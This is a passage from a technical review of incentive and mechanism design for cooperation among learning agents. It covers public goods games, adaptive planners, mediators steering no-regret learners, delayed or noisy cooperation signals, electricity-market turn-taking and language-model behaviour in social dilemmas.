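Guilt favours cooperation when most others cooperate, but envy makes contributing less attractive. Universal defection stays stable for every α and β. If β exceeds 0.2, universal cooperation is also stable, with a tipping point at (0.2 + α)/(α + β). With β = 0.5, the tipping point is 40% without envy (α = 0) and 70% with α = 0.5. The gap has the same shape as under the fine in LMFPPO-UBP.

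Envy can help when agents are able to punish one another. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) found that inequity aversion improved cooperation in sequential social dilemmas, games like Cleanup in which cooperating takes many steps. Willis and colleagues (2023) explain that when a selfish agent gets ahead, the others fall below average, which gives them a reason to punish it. Agents in the one-round game have no way to punish, so envy can only discourage contributors there.

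### Does this assume the dilemma away?

A social dilemma exists because agents pursue their own payoffs. Making them pursue the group's payoff instead could seem to remove the dilemma by assumption without solving it. Willis and colleagues (2023) make a related objection to inequity aversion and other added motivations. They argue that the source of the extra reward is often unexplained, and that independent, self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt such schemes. Radke and colleagues (2023) likewise doubt that agents from different manufacturers would all put the group first.

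The objection is weak when one designer trains every agent, because the rewards are then a design choice. GRPO-GCC changes them too. Shared rewards remove the dilemma in the original payoffs, but the agents still have to learn what helps the group, and shared rewards make this difficult.

If the agents have different owners, the owners need a reason to agree to share. Willis and colleagues (2023) propose binding contracts that redistribute payoffs, though these also require a currency that all the parties value equally. In the five-player game at r = 4, such a contract could raise everyone's payoff from 0 to 3. But if four owners sign and share equally among themselves, their agents will contribute regardless of what the fifth does. The fifth owner can then stay out, defect and earn 3.2, while the four who signed get 2.2 each. The contract therefore needs a condition that it takes effect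 only if all five sign, so that refusing leaves an owner with 0 instead of 3.

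## Incentives computed by a planner

Every scheme so far computes rewards from the state of the population, using a formula that the designer fixed before training. A designer can instead add a planner, an agent outside the game that works out the payments while the others learn. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) built a planner that could pay or fine each of two learners after seeing their actions.

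### Anticipating the next update

The planner tries to raise welfare, which here means the sum of the players' payoffs from the game itself, without the planner's payments. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this task, because a payment has no direct effect on welfare. It helps only if it changes what the players learn. Baumann and colleagues therefore make the planner look one learning step ahead:

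1. It predicts how each player will adjust its policy, assuming that the player follows the slope of its total reward, payments included.
2. It estimates welfare after those adjustments by multiplying each one by its effect on welfare and adding up the results.
3. It changes its own payment policy in the direction that raises this estimate fastest, minus a small charge for the money it hands out.

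In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so it adds 2 to welfare. Each player's policy is a single number, the log-odds of cooperating. If a player cooperates with probability x and the planner pays u for cooperation, the player's next update changes welfare by approximately

2ηx²(1 − x)²(u − 1),

where η is the player's learning rate. Each extra unit of u adds the same amount to this estimate, even when u is already above 1 and the player gains by cooperating. Only the charge for payments and a cap of 3 on their size hold the planner back.

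The factor x²(1 − x)² makes the planner slow to learn when players rarely cooperate. The planner's learning signal is about 360 times weaker at x = 1% than at x = 25%, where the experiments began. GRPO agents respond only to the sign of u − 1, so the planner would have almost no signal to learn from with them.

### Switching the planner off

Baumann and colleagues tested three games in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3.5 in Chicken and 2 in the Stag Hunt, while the cooperating partner gets 0, 2 and 0 respectively. After 4,000 rounds with the planner, they switched it off and let the players learn for another 4,000. The table gives averages over ten runs, where y is the probability that the other player cooperates.

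| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | −1 | 1 − 1.5y | 2y − 1 |
| Mutual cooperation without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Welfare after switching it off (maximum 6) | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

The reward gaps explain the differences. The Stag Hunt has a tipping point at 50% cooperation. The players started at 25%, and the planner moved them above the tipping point, where they had no reason to go back. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always yields 1 more reward than cooperating, so cooperation collapsed. In Chicken, a player does better by defecting if the other cooperates more than two thirds of the time. Mutual cooperation therefore isn't an equilibrium, but little welfare was lost because a single defector lowers it only from 6 to 5.5.

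The planner's spending does not reliably show whether it is still needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first learned to reward cooperation and later to fine defection, the same order as in Chen and colleagues' switching policy. Hardly anyone still defected, so its payments and fines shrank toward zero. But cooperation still depended on the threat of a fine and collapsed once that threat was gone.

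Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move money between the players. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and to an average of 69.2% in the Stag Hunt, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. Seven runs at about 99% and three near zero would produce those figures. The researchers suggest that redistribution works badly in the Stag Hunt because it can't make mutual defection less attractive for both players at once. But moving slightly more than 1 from a lone defector to its partner would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, and the cap allowed that. So the failed runs probably resulted from how the planner learned, not from a limit of redistribution.

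In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, the players again learned to cooperate with the planner and to defect without it.

### Steering learners with low regret

The look-ahead rule requires knowing how the players learn. Later work makes a weaker assumption, about their regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total reward it would have earned with the best single strategy in hindsight, minus what it did earn, holding fixed the others' actions and the payments on offer. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Many algorithms keep total regret near √T, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

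Not every learner is a no-regret learner. A Q-learner that never stops exploring 1% of the time keeps adding to its regret. In the PPO-ACT populations that kept cooperating at r = 4, each agent's regret grew by 1 every round because it could have earned 1 more by defecting.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that knows the game, observes the play and can pay the players but not fine them. Its goal is to bring the players to a chosen equilibrium while its average payment per round falls to zero.

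In the Stag Hunt above, the mediator promises every cooperator a small bonus α, plus 1 more if the other player defects. Cooperating is now better by at least α whatever the other player does. Once both players cooperate, the mediator doesn't owe the extra 1 and pays each player only α.

The general rule for games in which everyone moves once is the same, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A player who follows the target receives α, plus 1 if anybody else departs from it. The main theorem then takes three steps:

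1. Each departure from the target costs a player at least α, so a player with low regret can't depart often. If ε is the players' combined average regret per round, multiplied by a constant, they depart in at most a share ε/α of rounds.
2. The average payment is at most α for following the target plus ε/α for insurance.
3. A large α makes the bonus expensive, and a small α allows many departures. Setting α = √ε balances the two and keeps both the average payment and the distance from the target below 2√ε.

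If regret grows as √T, this bound shrinks in proportion to one over the fourth root of T. For five players with regret of exactly √T, the bound is 0.28 after a million rounds and 0.028 after ten billion. Total payments may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed total budget isn't enough, using a game in which two players can coordinate on A or B and the mediator wants B. The players stay at A unless the payments on offer make A a bad choice, and in those rounds they take the money. Each such round uses more than half a unit of the budget, so there can't be many of them. The players' regret stays low, and after the money runs out they play A forever.

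Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves players make, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. In that case, no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough for every game. A cap that grows slowly with T works, but the guaranteed bound on average payments shrinks only as one over the eighth root of T. In simulations on standard test games, a cap of 8 or less was usually enough to bring the players to the exact equilibrium.

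Payments alone may also fail if the target is a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random with particular probabilities. The mediator then needs to send the players recommendations as well.

### Why some targets need lasting payment

These results require the target to be an equilibrium already. If it isn't, some agent would gain an amount d by leaving it when everyone else stays. If the mediator pays that agent less than d on average for staying, the agent's regret grows by the difference in every round, which can't continue if the agent is a no-regret learner. So the average payment can't fall below d, however long the agents have been cooperating.

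In the lattice public goods game, d is 5 − r when every agent cooperates. At r = 4, a mediator that can only pay must give each agent at least 1 per round, or 40,000 across the lattice. Each agent's payment is about 7% of the 15 it earns from the game. A planner that can also fine defectors may spend almost nothing, but it must stay ready to impose the fine, as the prisoner's dilemma test showed.

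In the three-player threshold game, by contrast, everyone gets 3.5 if at least two players contribute 1. Having exactly two contributors is an equilibrium, because each would lose 2.5 by stopping. A mediator could move the players there from universal defection by promising to compensate two chosen contributors if the other players deviate. Once the players reached the equilibrium, the mediator would owe nothing.

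### When the mediator doesn't know the game

A mediator that doesn't know the players' payoffs can learn them by offering payments. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) has the mediator offer to pay for a particular action and observe whether the player takes it. If the player does, the payment probably exceeds what the player loses by taking that action. Repeating the test with higher or lower offers narrows the estimate of that loss. The mediator mixes these tests with steering and sees only the outcome of each round. Its average payment still falls to zero, and play approaches the equilibrium that best meets the mediator's objective.

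The method becomes impractical for large populations because it tests every combination of actions. For n players with two actions each, learning all the payoff differences to within e takes about 2ⁿn³/e² rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With e = 0.1, that is about 400,000 rounds for five players and 100 million for ten.

Mean-field games avoid this growth by treating the population as a distribution. Agents are interchangeable, and each one's reward depends on its own situation and action and on the share of the population in each combination of situation and action. A single agent is too small to change those shares noticeably. An equilibrium is a policy that is a best response to the distribution that arises when everyone uses it. The well-mixed approximation makes the same simplification, but mean-field games also let agents move between situations over several steps, as drivers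 move between roads. The lattice game doesn't fit this model because each agent has a large effect on its neighbours.

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies steering in a mean-field game when the mediator knows neither the agents' rewards nor how their actions move them from one state to the next. The mediator has a utility function that scores every distribution of the population. In each round it sets payments, then observes the whole distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent, with noisy readings of that agent's rewards.

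At first, the mediator doesn't know which distributions are possible, so it can't pay agents to produce the best one. Widmer and colleagues instead have it steer agents toward a policy, using payments that discourage departures from that policy in the situations agents actually reach. The mediator keeps a set of models that fit its observations and picks the model and policy with the highest predicted utility. The population does well if the prediction is accurate, and otherwise the mediator gathers data that rule the model out.

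The target therefore changes during training, although the number of changes grows only with the logarithm of T. Agents must be able to follow each change, so the researchers assume they have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole period.

They guarantee the following for agents whose regret grows as √T:

- **Distance from the target.** The total shortfall in utility grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round falls to zero.
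- **Cost when agents have no rewards of their own.** Total payments also grow roughly as T^(3/4), so the average payment falls to zero.
- **Cost when agents have their own rewards.** Payments exceed those of a baseline scheme by a total that grows roughly as T^(3/4), if the unknown rewards have a simple enough form. The baseline itself may cost a fixed amount in every round.

The baseline tops up every action to the highest reward the game can give, so agents have no preference of their own. In the public goods game at r = 4, the highest reward is 16. When everyone cooperates, each agent earns 15 and receives a top-up of 1, which is the unavoidable minimum. When everyone defects, however, each agent receives a top-up of 16. A mediator that knew r could start cooperation by offering cooperators a little over 1 and defectors nothing. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that schemes with smaller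 top-ups may exist.

Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how long steering takes in practice or how it works with agents whose regret isn't low.

### Differentiating through the equilibrium

A designer with a model of the game can choose the incentives before any agent faces them. In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) describe the incentives with adjustable numbers, such as prices or neural network weights, and search for the values that give the best result once the agents reach equilibrium.

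Their algorithm, AMID, first computes an approximate equilibrium in several hundred small steps, each of which shifts probability toward actions with higher value. It then works backwards through the steps to find how a small change in each incentive would change the final outcome, and adjusts the incentives accordingly. The planner of Baumann and colleagues calculates only one step ahead. Storing every intermediate result could take a lot of memory, so AMID recomputes some of them instead. In one test with 25 rounds of play, it used 826 megabytes, compared with about 17,000 for the standard method.

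The calculation replaces a game of N agents with its mean-field version. Corecco and colleagues prove that, if rewards and movements change smoothly with the distribution, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a population 100 times as large has a bound one tenth the size. This holds for the error in both the designer's objective and the amount an agent could gain by deviating.

Auctions don't meet the smoothness condition because a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner, but a separate proof establishes the same rate for them.

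AMID was tested on two kinds of game. In the first, people on a beach want to be near a bar but away from crowds, and the algorithm sets a price for each spot to reduce crowding. In the second, a seller auctions many identical goods over four or five rounds, and a neural network with about 200,000 weights sets the quantity and price for each round. Bidders' valuations stayed fixed in one version of the auction and changed between rounds in another. In a third, the initial distribution of valuations varied and winners could return to bid again. AMID earned more revenue than both an auction in which winners pay their bids and search methods that don't use derivatives. With about 100 bidders, actual revenue was already very close to the mean-field prediction.

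A game with a tipping point would be harder for this method. Suppose a designer used it to choose ρ in the GCC bonus at r = 4, always computing the outcome from an even split. By the formula for the reward gap, cooperation dies out if ρ is below 0.57 and settles at 83% or more if ρ is higher. A designer who started at ρ = 0.3 would see almost no change in the final outcome from a slightly larger bonus, and might conclude that bonuses don't work. Looking one step ahead would help, at least with learners that respond to the size of the gap, because a larger bonus slows the decline of cooperation even when it can't stop it.

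### Withdrawing the payments when play is repeated

Universal cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the one-round public goods game when r is below 5, but it can be an equilibrium outcome if the same agents keep meeting. Suppose five players at r = 4 each cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player earns 3 per round by cooperating. Defecting brings 3.2 once and nothing afterwards. If the player multiplies each later round's reward by a further factor of γ, cooperating is at least as good when

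3/(1 − γ) ≥ 3.2,

which requires γ to be at least 0.0625. Even players who care little about the future would have a reason to keep cooperating after the payments ended.

This works only if the players have learned to retaliate, and rewarding cooperation doesn't teach them to. If a constant bonus exceeds what an agent loses by cooperating, the agent does best in each round by cooperating, whatever the others do. It may learn to cooperate unconditionally, and defectors can then exploit it as soon as the bonus ends. The players in the prisoner's dilemma test couldn't have learned to retaliate, because each player's policy was a single probability, which can't respond to the partner's earlier moves.

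The steering theorems don't close this gap. Zhang and colleagues require only that the observed outcomes match the target equilibrium, and they note that strategies may differ from it in situations that don't arise. If everyone cooperates, agents never face a defector, so their responses to one may differ from the equilibrium's. To withdraw its payments, a mediator would first have to induce some defections and reward agents for responding to them. It could then test the result by introducing a few defectors before it stopped paying.

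### The planner's goal and knowledge

A sceptic could object that a planner still needs someone to specify which outcome is good, and enough information about the game and the agents to bring that outcome about. A designer with that goal and information could often write down a suitable incentive directly. At r = 4, for instance, a reward of 1.01 for each cooperator is enough.

The experiments give the point about knowledge some support. When Baumann and colleagues had their planner estimate the effects of payments using samples of play instead of calculating them exactly, mutual cooperation fell from about 99% to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken. It stayed at 96% in the Stag Hunt, where cooperation sustains itself once established. The planner also paid out between four and eleven times as much per round.

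The later steering results resolve much of this part of the objection, since the mediator can learn the payoffs as it goes. But they rely on other assumptions about the agents. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that each agent keeps separate learning records for test rounds and steering rounds, so that the tests don't affect its behaviour in the rest of the game. A population that shares one network, as in GRPO-GCC, would have to be redesigned to keep separate records.

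In the public goods game, a planner is most useful when r is unknown or changes over time. It could offer a bonus, wait for the agents' behaviour to settle, then raise the offer if they defect and lower it if they cooperate. If the cost of cooperating lies between 0 and 5, halving the range seven times would locate it to within 0.04. But the agents would have to keep trying cooperation, or the planner would overestimate the cost.

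A planner cannot work out its goal just by learning about the game. Widmer and colleagues extend their method to a mediator with an unknown utility function, but the mediator must still observe noisy scores from that function. The theorems also hold for harmful goals. Zhang and colleagues use a mediator whose goal is to minimise the players' welfare in one of their proofs, and Corecco and colleagues design auctions that maximise what the seller takes from the bidders.

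Fixed rules depend on a goal too, but less visibly. A designer who chooses a bonus that vanishes at universal cooperation also decides that some agents should keep defecting. With a planner, the designer has to state the objective, so others can at least examine it.

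## When the signal is delayed, noisy or followed by only some agents

The calculations for GCC assume that the institution knows the exact cooperation rate at every moment and that every agent learns from the bonus. A real institution might have to work from old figures, a sample or the agents' own reports, and some agents might ignore the scheme.

### Delay through a shared resource

Researchers have studied delay in games with environmental feedback. In these games, the agents' choices slowly change a shared resource, such as a pasture, and the state of the resource changes the reward for each choice. The resource acts like a delayed population-level signal because its condition depends on how many agents cooperated in the past.

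Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, track the cooperation rate g and the condition of the resource n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). When the resource is full, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting pays 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator, and 1 more against a defector. When the resource is depleted, cooperating has an advantage instead, of 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In between, the reward gap is

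Δ = (1 + g)(1 − 2n),

so cooperating pays more whenever the resource is less than half full. The resource changes according to

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θg − (1 − g)],

where θ is the rate at which cooperators restore it relative to the rate at which defectors degrade it. With θ = 2, the resource recovers whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

Suppose the resource is depleted and few agents cooperate. Cooperating then has the higher payoff, so it spreads and the resource recovers. Once the resource is more than half full, defecting has the higher payoff and cooperation declines. When fewer than a third of agents cooperate, the resource shrinks again and the cycle restarts. With these payoffs, the swings neither grow nor fade, and their size depends only on where the population starts.

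### When the population settles and when it cycles

With other payoffs, the swings can grow or die out. The outcome depends on four gains, which Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, describe as incentives to lead or follow a change. An agent leads if it switches while everyone else still does the opposite, and follows if it switches after everyone else has. The table shows these gains for two of Weitz and colleagues' examples:

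| | Swings grow | Swings die out |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from leading a switch to defection (full resource) | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Gain from leading a switch to cooperation (depleted resource) | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Product of the two | 0.13 | 2.85 |
| Gain from following a switch to defection | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Gain from following a switch to cooperation | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Product of the two | 0.38 | 1.50 |

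When all four gains are positive, the population overshoots if the product for following is larger than the product for leading, because each change speeds up as more agents join it. The swings grow, and the population comes closer to the extremes on each cycle and stays near them for longer. If the product for leading is larger, the population settles on a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and the resource stays partly depleted.

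Weitz and colleagues also show that the population can avoid lasting depletion only if an agent does better by cooperating than by defecting when the resource is depleted and everyone else defects. GCC fails in the same situation because a lone cooperator gains nothing from it.

In their model, the speed of the resource doesn't affect whether the population cycles. Tilman and colleagues found that this is a special case, because the resource changes only through the agents' actions. If it also regrows or decays by itself, cycles last only if it responds slowly compared with the agents. In one of their examples, the resource n moves toward the current cooperation rate g at speed ε, so dn/dt = ε(g − n). A stability calculation with their payoffs gives cycles only when ε is below about 0.065. A faster resource follows the cooperation rate so closely that the swings fade.

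Slow feedback does not guarantee cycles either. In Tilman and colleagues' simplest fishery model, leading and following have equal payoffs, and the population never cycles. Speed had a similar effect in *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback*, where each part of a population has its own resource. The simulations stopped oscillating and reached a steady state when the resources updated fast enough.

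*Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) removes the delay by setting the state of the environment equal to the current cooperation rate, g. In one of its cases, the reward gap is 1 − 2g, so the population settles with half its members cooperating. If the state were instead a separate resource, n, as in Weitz and colleagues' model, the same payoffs would give a gap of 1 − 2n and the population would cycle forever.

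Instant feedback can still produce a tipping point. In another case, Chen, Zhang and Li set the gap to 2g − 1, so a well-mixed population needs to start with more than 50% cooperators to reach universal cooperation. On a 100 × 100 lattice of imitators, however, populations that started with just over 10% reached it, because cooperators formed clusters. In the first case, the lattice instead lowered cooperation from 50% to about 35%.

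### A late count in the GCC bonus

The same analysis applies to a GCC bonus based on old information. Let m be the measured cooperation rate, and suppose it follows the true rate with a lag τ, as a running average would:

dm/dt = (g − m)/τ.

The bonus percentage now depends on m, while a cooperator's payoff still depends on g:

Δ = (r − 5) + ρm(1 − m)[r(1 + 4g) − 5].

The lag doesn't move the tipping point or the upper state, since m equals g whenever the population isn't changing, but it can make the upper state unstable. While m stays fixed, a rise in g increases both the cooperators' payoffs and the size of their bonus, so agents gain more by cooperating after others do than by cooperating first. With an up-to-date count, the bonus percentage falls as cooperation rises, which cancels this effect.

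Under the replicator equation with ρ = 1, the upper state remains stable when the count is somewhat outdated. It becomes unstable when the lag exceeds about 12 units of time at r = 4, or about 4 units at r = 3.6. Both limits are longer than the 1.3 or 1.4 units, approximately, in which a small disturbance shrinks by almost two thirds when there is no lag.

A very old count could end cooperation altogether. With r = 4 and a lag of 50 units, a small disturbance grows into widening swings in cooperation. Eventually cooperation falls quickly while the measured rate is still above 90%, so the bonus stays small. By the time the measured rate reaches 50%, where the bonus percentage is highest, hardly any cooperators are left to receive it, and everyone ends up defecting. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, by contrast, cooperation returns because cooperating gives the higher payoff when everyone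 else defects.

GRPO agents don't slow down as the gap shrinks, so a lag would make them overshoot by as far as they move before the count reflects the change. The published GRPO-GCC algorithm uses a current count at every iteration, so the oscillations seen on the lattice at r = 3.6 don't require a delayed signal.

### Delayed consequences for far-sighted learners

Delay can help agents that value future rewards. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied Q-learners in an environment that switches between a productive and a degraded state. In the two-player version, a player who cooperates gives up c, and the other player gains b_A in the productive state or b_B in the degraded one. The next round is played in the productive state if both players cooperate and in the degraded state otherwise.

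Cooperating in both states is stable if

γ > c/(b_A − b_B),

where γ is the discount factor. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, γ only has to exceed one third. The agents don't need to remember what the other player did, because the state of the environment already reflects it.

The feedback weakens in larger groups. In their public goods game, the productive state becomes degraded with a probability equal to the share of defectors in the group, and only unanimous cooperation restores it. Cooperating in both states is then stable for groups of size

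k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided the second term is at least 1. With enhancement factors of 2.8 and 1.2 and γ close to 1, the limit is about 4.4. A group of four can therefore sustain cooperation, although each contributor gets back only 70% of its contribution even in the productive state. A group of five can't. In simulations with 105 agents, Geng and colleagues found cooperation in groups of three, and less of it as groups grew.

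This kind of environmental feedback would give GRPO agents no reason to cooperate, because they count only the current round.

### Errors in the count

Even a current count may be wrong. The formula with m shows when an error would matter. At r = 3.6 and ρ = 1, the tipping point lies near 49%, and the sign of the gap depends on the true and measured rates as follows:

| True cooperation rate | Measured rates at which cooperating pays more |
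|---|---|
| 48% | None |
| 48.7% | 47.6% to 52.4% |
| 50% | 40.7% to 59.3% |
| 60% | 26.2% to 73.8% |
| 85% | 15.2% to 84.8% |

If 48.7% of the population cooperates, an exact count gives a slightly positive gap, but a reading of 47% gives a slightly negative one. GRPO agents respond only to the gap's sign, so this small error would turn a full-sized push toward cooperation into an equally large push away from it.

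But this sensitivity is confined to a narrow range. If half the agents cooperate, the reading has to be wrong by more than nine points to reverse the sign. The bonus percentage is nearly flat around its peak, so it barely changes when the measured rate is off by a few points. An institution could estimate g by checking 100 randomly chosen agents out of 40,000. With half the agents cooperating, about 6% of such samples would give the wrong sign. However, everyone's bonus depends on the same reading, so these errors wouldn't average out across the population within an iteration.

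At r = 4, the tipping point of 34% is on the slope of the curve, and the effect of an error depends on its direction. A reading of 29% would start a decline when the true cooperation rate is 36%, and a reading of 45% would reverse a decline when the true rate is 32%. An institution that deliberately overstated cooperation could therefore save a population that would collapse if the institution reported the true rate.

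When cooperation is nearly universal, overstating the count has the opposite effect. At r = 3.6, a count that is always five points too high lowers the upper stable state from 85% to 78%, and one that is always five points too low raises it to 91%.

The switching policy uses the count of cooperators to choose between rewards and penalties, so a miscount can lead to the wrong choice. With r = 4 and a budget of 0.52 per head, suppose 45% cooperate but the institution measures 51% and imposes penalties. The penalties add only 0.93 to the gain from cooperating, which is less than the cost of 1. Raising the budget to just over 0.56 per head would keep the gain above 1.

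Noise in the agents' own learning, however, can help them leave a bad equilibrium. Geng and colleagues started Q-learners at mutual defection in a Stag Hunt, and the agents switched to cooperation sooner when they updated their estimates from smaller batches of experience. For the payoffs in that test, the leading term of the published formula implies that escapes become roughly 500 times rarer for every ten interactions added to a batch. The same noise rarely undoes cooperation, which lasts much longer than defection in that game.

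### What happens if agents lie

Agents have an incentive to lie if GCC rewards reported cooperation instead of actual cooperation. In an evenly split population at r = 4 and ρ = 1, a defector earns 8 before any bonus. Claiming to have cooperated adds 25%, which raises its payoff to 10, compared with 8.75 for an honest cooperator. Every defector therefore gains by lying, but if they all lie, the reported cooperation rate is 100%, the bonus falls to zero, and agents face the same dilemma as they would without GCC.

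Audits could deter them. If the institution checks 10% of claims, withholds the bonus from liars and fines them, the fine has to exceed 18 to make this lie unprofitable.

The institution doesn't have to ask agents for reports when it only needs the total. In the public goods game, it can work out how many agents contributed from the size of each pot, so false reports can't distort g. But GCC pays only the cooperators, so the institution also needs to know who contributed, and it can't tell that from the size of the pot.

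Reputation systems also depend on information about individuals, though they may tolerate gaps in it. Geng and colleagues studied agents who see a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume that the partner is good. Cooperating only with partners judged good is stable if γq > c/b. When the benefit b is five times the cost c and γ is close to 1, agents need to see the reputation only slightly more than 20% of the time. This result does not cover false reputations.

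### Electricity use with only some adopters

Electricity meters record total demand, so an incentive based on demand doesn't require customers to report their plans. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) contrasts such incentives with centrally controlled schemes, which users can exploit by giving false information.

The agents choose when to run household appliances. Electricity costs more per unit when demand is high, so households gain as a group if some move away from the popular hours, but each prefers the others to move. In one example, two households both want to run a 5 kW appliance for the same ten hours. If they do, each pays $500. If one moves, it pays $250 for electricity and bears $300 of inconvenience, while the other pays only $250. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but the household that moved is $50 worse off.

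A simpler version has two actions, with p standing for the extra inconvenience of moving. The table gives each player's cost, with the row player's first:

| | Other keeps preferred time | Other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps preferred time | 1, 1 | 0, 1 + p |
| Moves | 1 + p, 0 | 2 + p, 2 + p |

When p is between 0 and 1, keeping the preferred time always has a lower cost for the individual household, but the total cost is lowest when exactly one household moves. If the game continues, the households can take turns moving. At p = 0.5, taking turns has an average cost of 0.75 per day, 25% less than if neither ever moves. Turn-taking is an equilibrium if the households' discount factor δ is greater than p.

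Being an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that agents will learn it. Perera and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of replicator dynamics with p = 0.5, and at δ = 0.51 most ended with both players keeping their preferred time. They then gave the agents an added reward, which an agent receives only if three conditions hold:

- It has cooperated, meaning that it accepted a higher cost than its best response and thereby lowered prices for others.
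- Its own cost is below its average.
- The population's cost is below its average.

The second and third conditions stop the scheme from rewarding an agent for a sacrifice that no other agent reciprocates. The reward is larger for larger sacrifices, and an agent can calculate it from its own schedule, total demand and prices.

With this reward, the simulated populations learned to take turns even at δ = 0.51. However, the reward was very large, worth 49 at that δ, compared with daily costs of about 1. Nobody has to pay it, but we can tell little from this result about how small it could be.

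Perera and colleagues also trained pairs of reinforcement learners in a fuller model based on Australian electricity data. With one appliance each, the agents learned to alternate. In a test with four appliances in total, the reward helped the agents find the better of two equilibria more often.

### Who gains when only one side adopts

To study partial adoption, Perera and colleagues gave the added reward to one of the two populations and left the other with the basic payoffs. Both ended up with lower costs than if neither had adopted, but the non-adopters often gained more. Adopters are more likely to start by moving, so the non-adopters usually get the first turn at the preferred time. The published payoffs show how much that is worth at p = 0.5 if the adopter always moves first:

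| Discount factor δ | Adopter's cost | Non-adopter's cost | Cost if neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1 |

These are discounted daily averages. At δ = 0.51, the adopter saves less than 1% and the non-adopter saves almost half. The adopter is slightly better off than before, so it has no reason to leave the scheme. But a household that could choose its role would prefer to be the non-adopter.

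A non-adopter could also refuse to take turns and always keep its preferred time. The turn-taking strategies copy the other player's last move, so an adopter would give up its preferred time once, lose an extra 0.5, and then keep its own preferred time too. This limits exploitation in the simple game, where agents choose among three strategies, but a learning agent with several appliances might not respond as quickly.

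The partial-adoption test compares two whole populations and doesn't vary the share of users within one, so it doesn't show what would happen if, say, 10% of a city's households adopted. One household barely affects the city's costs, so whether its sacrifice met the third condition would depend mostly on what other households did.

### Showing a statistic to language models

Language models can respond immediately to a population statistic in their prompt, whether or not it affects their payoffs. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) told three open-weight models that X% of a community believed cooperating was good, then asked them to advise a player in a single two-player game. They varied the percentage, which had no effect on the payoffs, and collected 1,000 responses for each condition.

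In Snowdrift, one of the games tested, both players receive 3 if at least one cooperates. A lone cooperator loses 1.5, while two cooperators lose 0.75 each. If a share g of potential partners cooperates, cooperating earns 1.5 − 2.25g more than defecting on average, so defecting earns more once g exceeds two thirds. All three models tended to cooperate less as the stated percentage rose, as if widespread approval of cooperation made it safe to defect. When the prompt showed only the game and the percentage, cooperation was lowest at percentages between 65% and 90%.

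When the prompt also described the player as caring about money, conforming to the community and being consistent, the trend reversed, and the models generally cooperated more as X rose. The same statistic can therefore encourage either cooperation or defection, depending on the motives the prompt gives the player.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the models almost always defected, except when the prompt mentioned conformity and didn't ask them to state a belief. When the prompt did ask for a belief, they endorsed cooperation more often as X rose, but still defected. Klingborg and colleagues suggest that stating the popular belief gave the models a way to conform without cooperating. An institution that measured cooperation by counting such statements would overestimate it.

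### Paying language models by what the group does

Other experiments make the agents' payoffs depend on a group statistic. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a version of the El Farol game, in which agents decide whether to go to a bar. Each visitor earns 10 if fewer than 70% of the agents go and loses 2 otherwise, while staying home earns 1. The gain from going, relative to staying home, drops from +9 to −3 at the threshold, so agents have to predict the others' choices. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language models coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines when sharing a limited resource.

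*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to the size of an incentive. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round for ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5, and by contributing exactly 120, or 20 each, when p is above 0.5. Each player sees all past contributions but not the running total.

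Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. Four of the models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. In an earlier human experiment with the same rules, half the groups reached the target at a risk of p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1.

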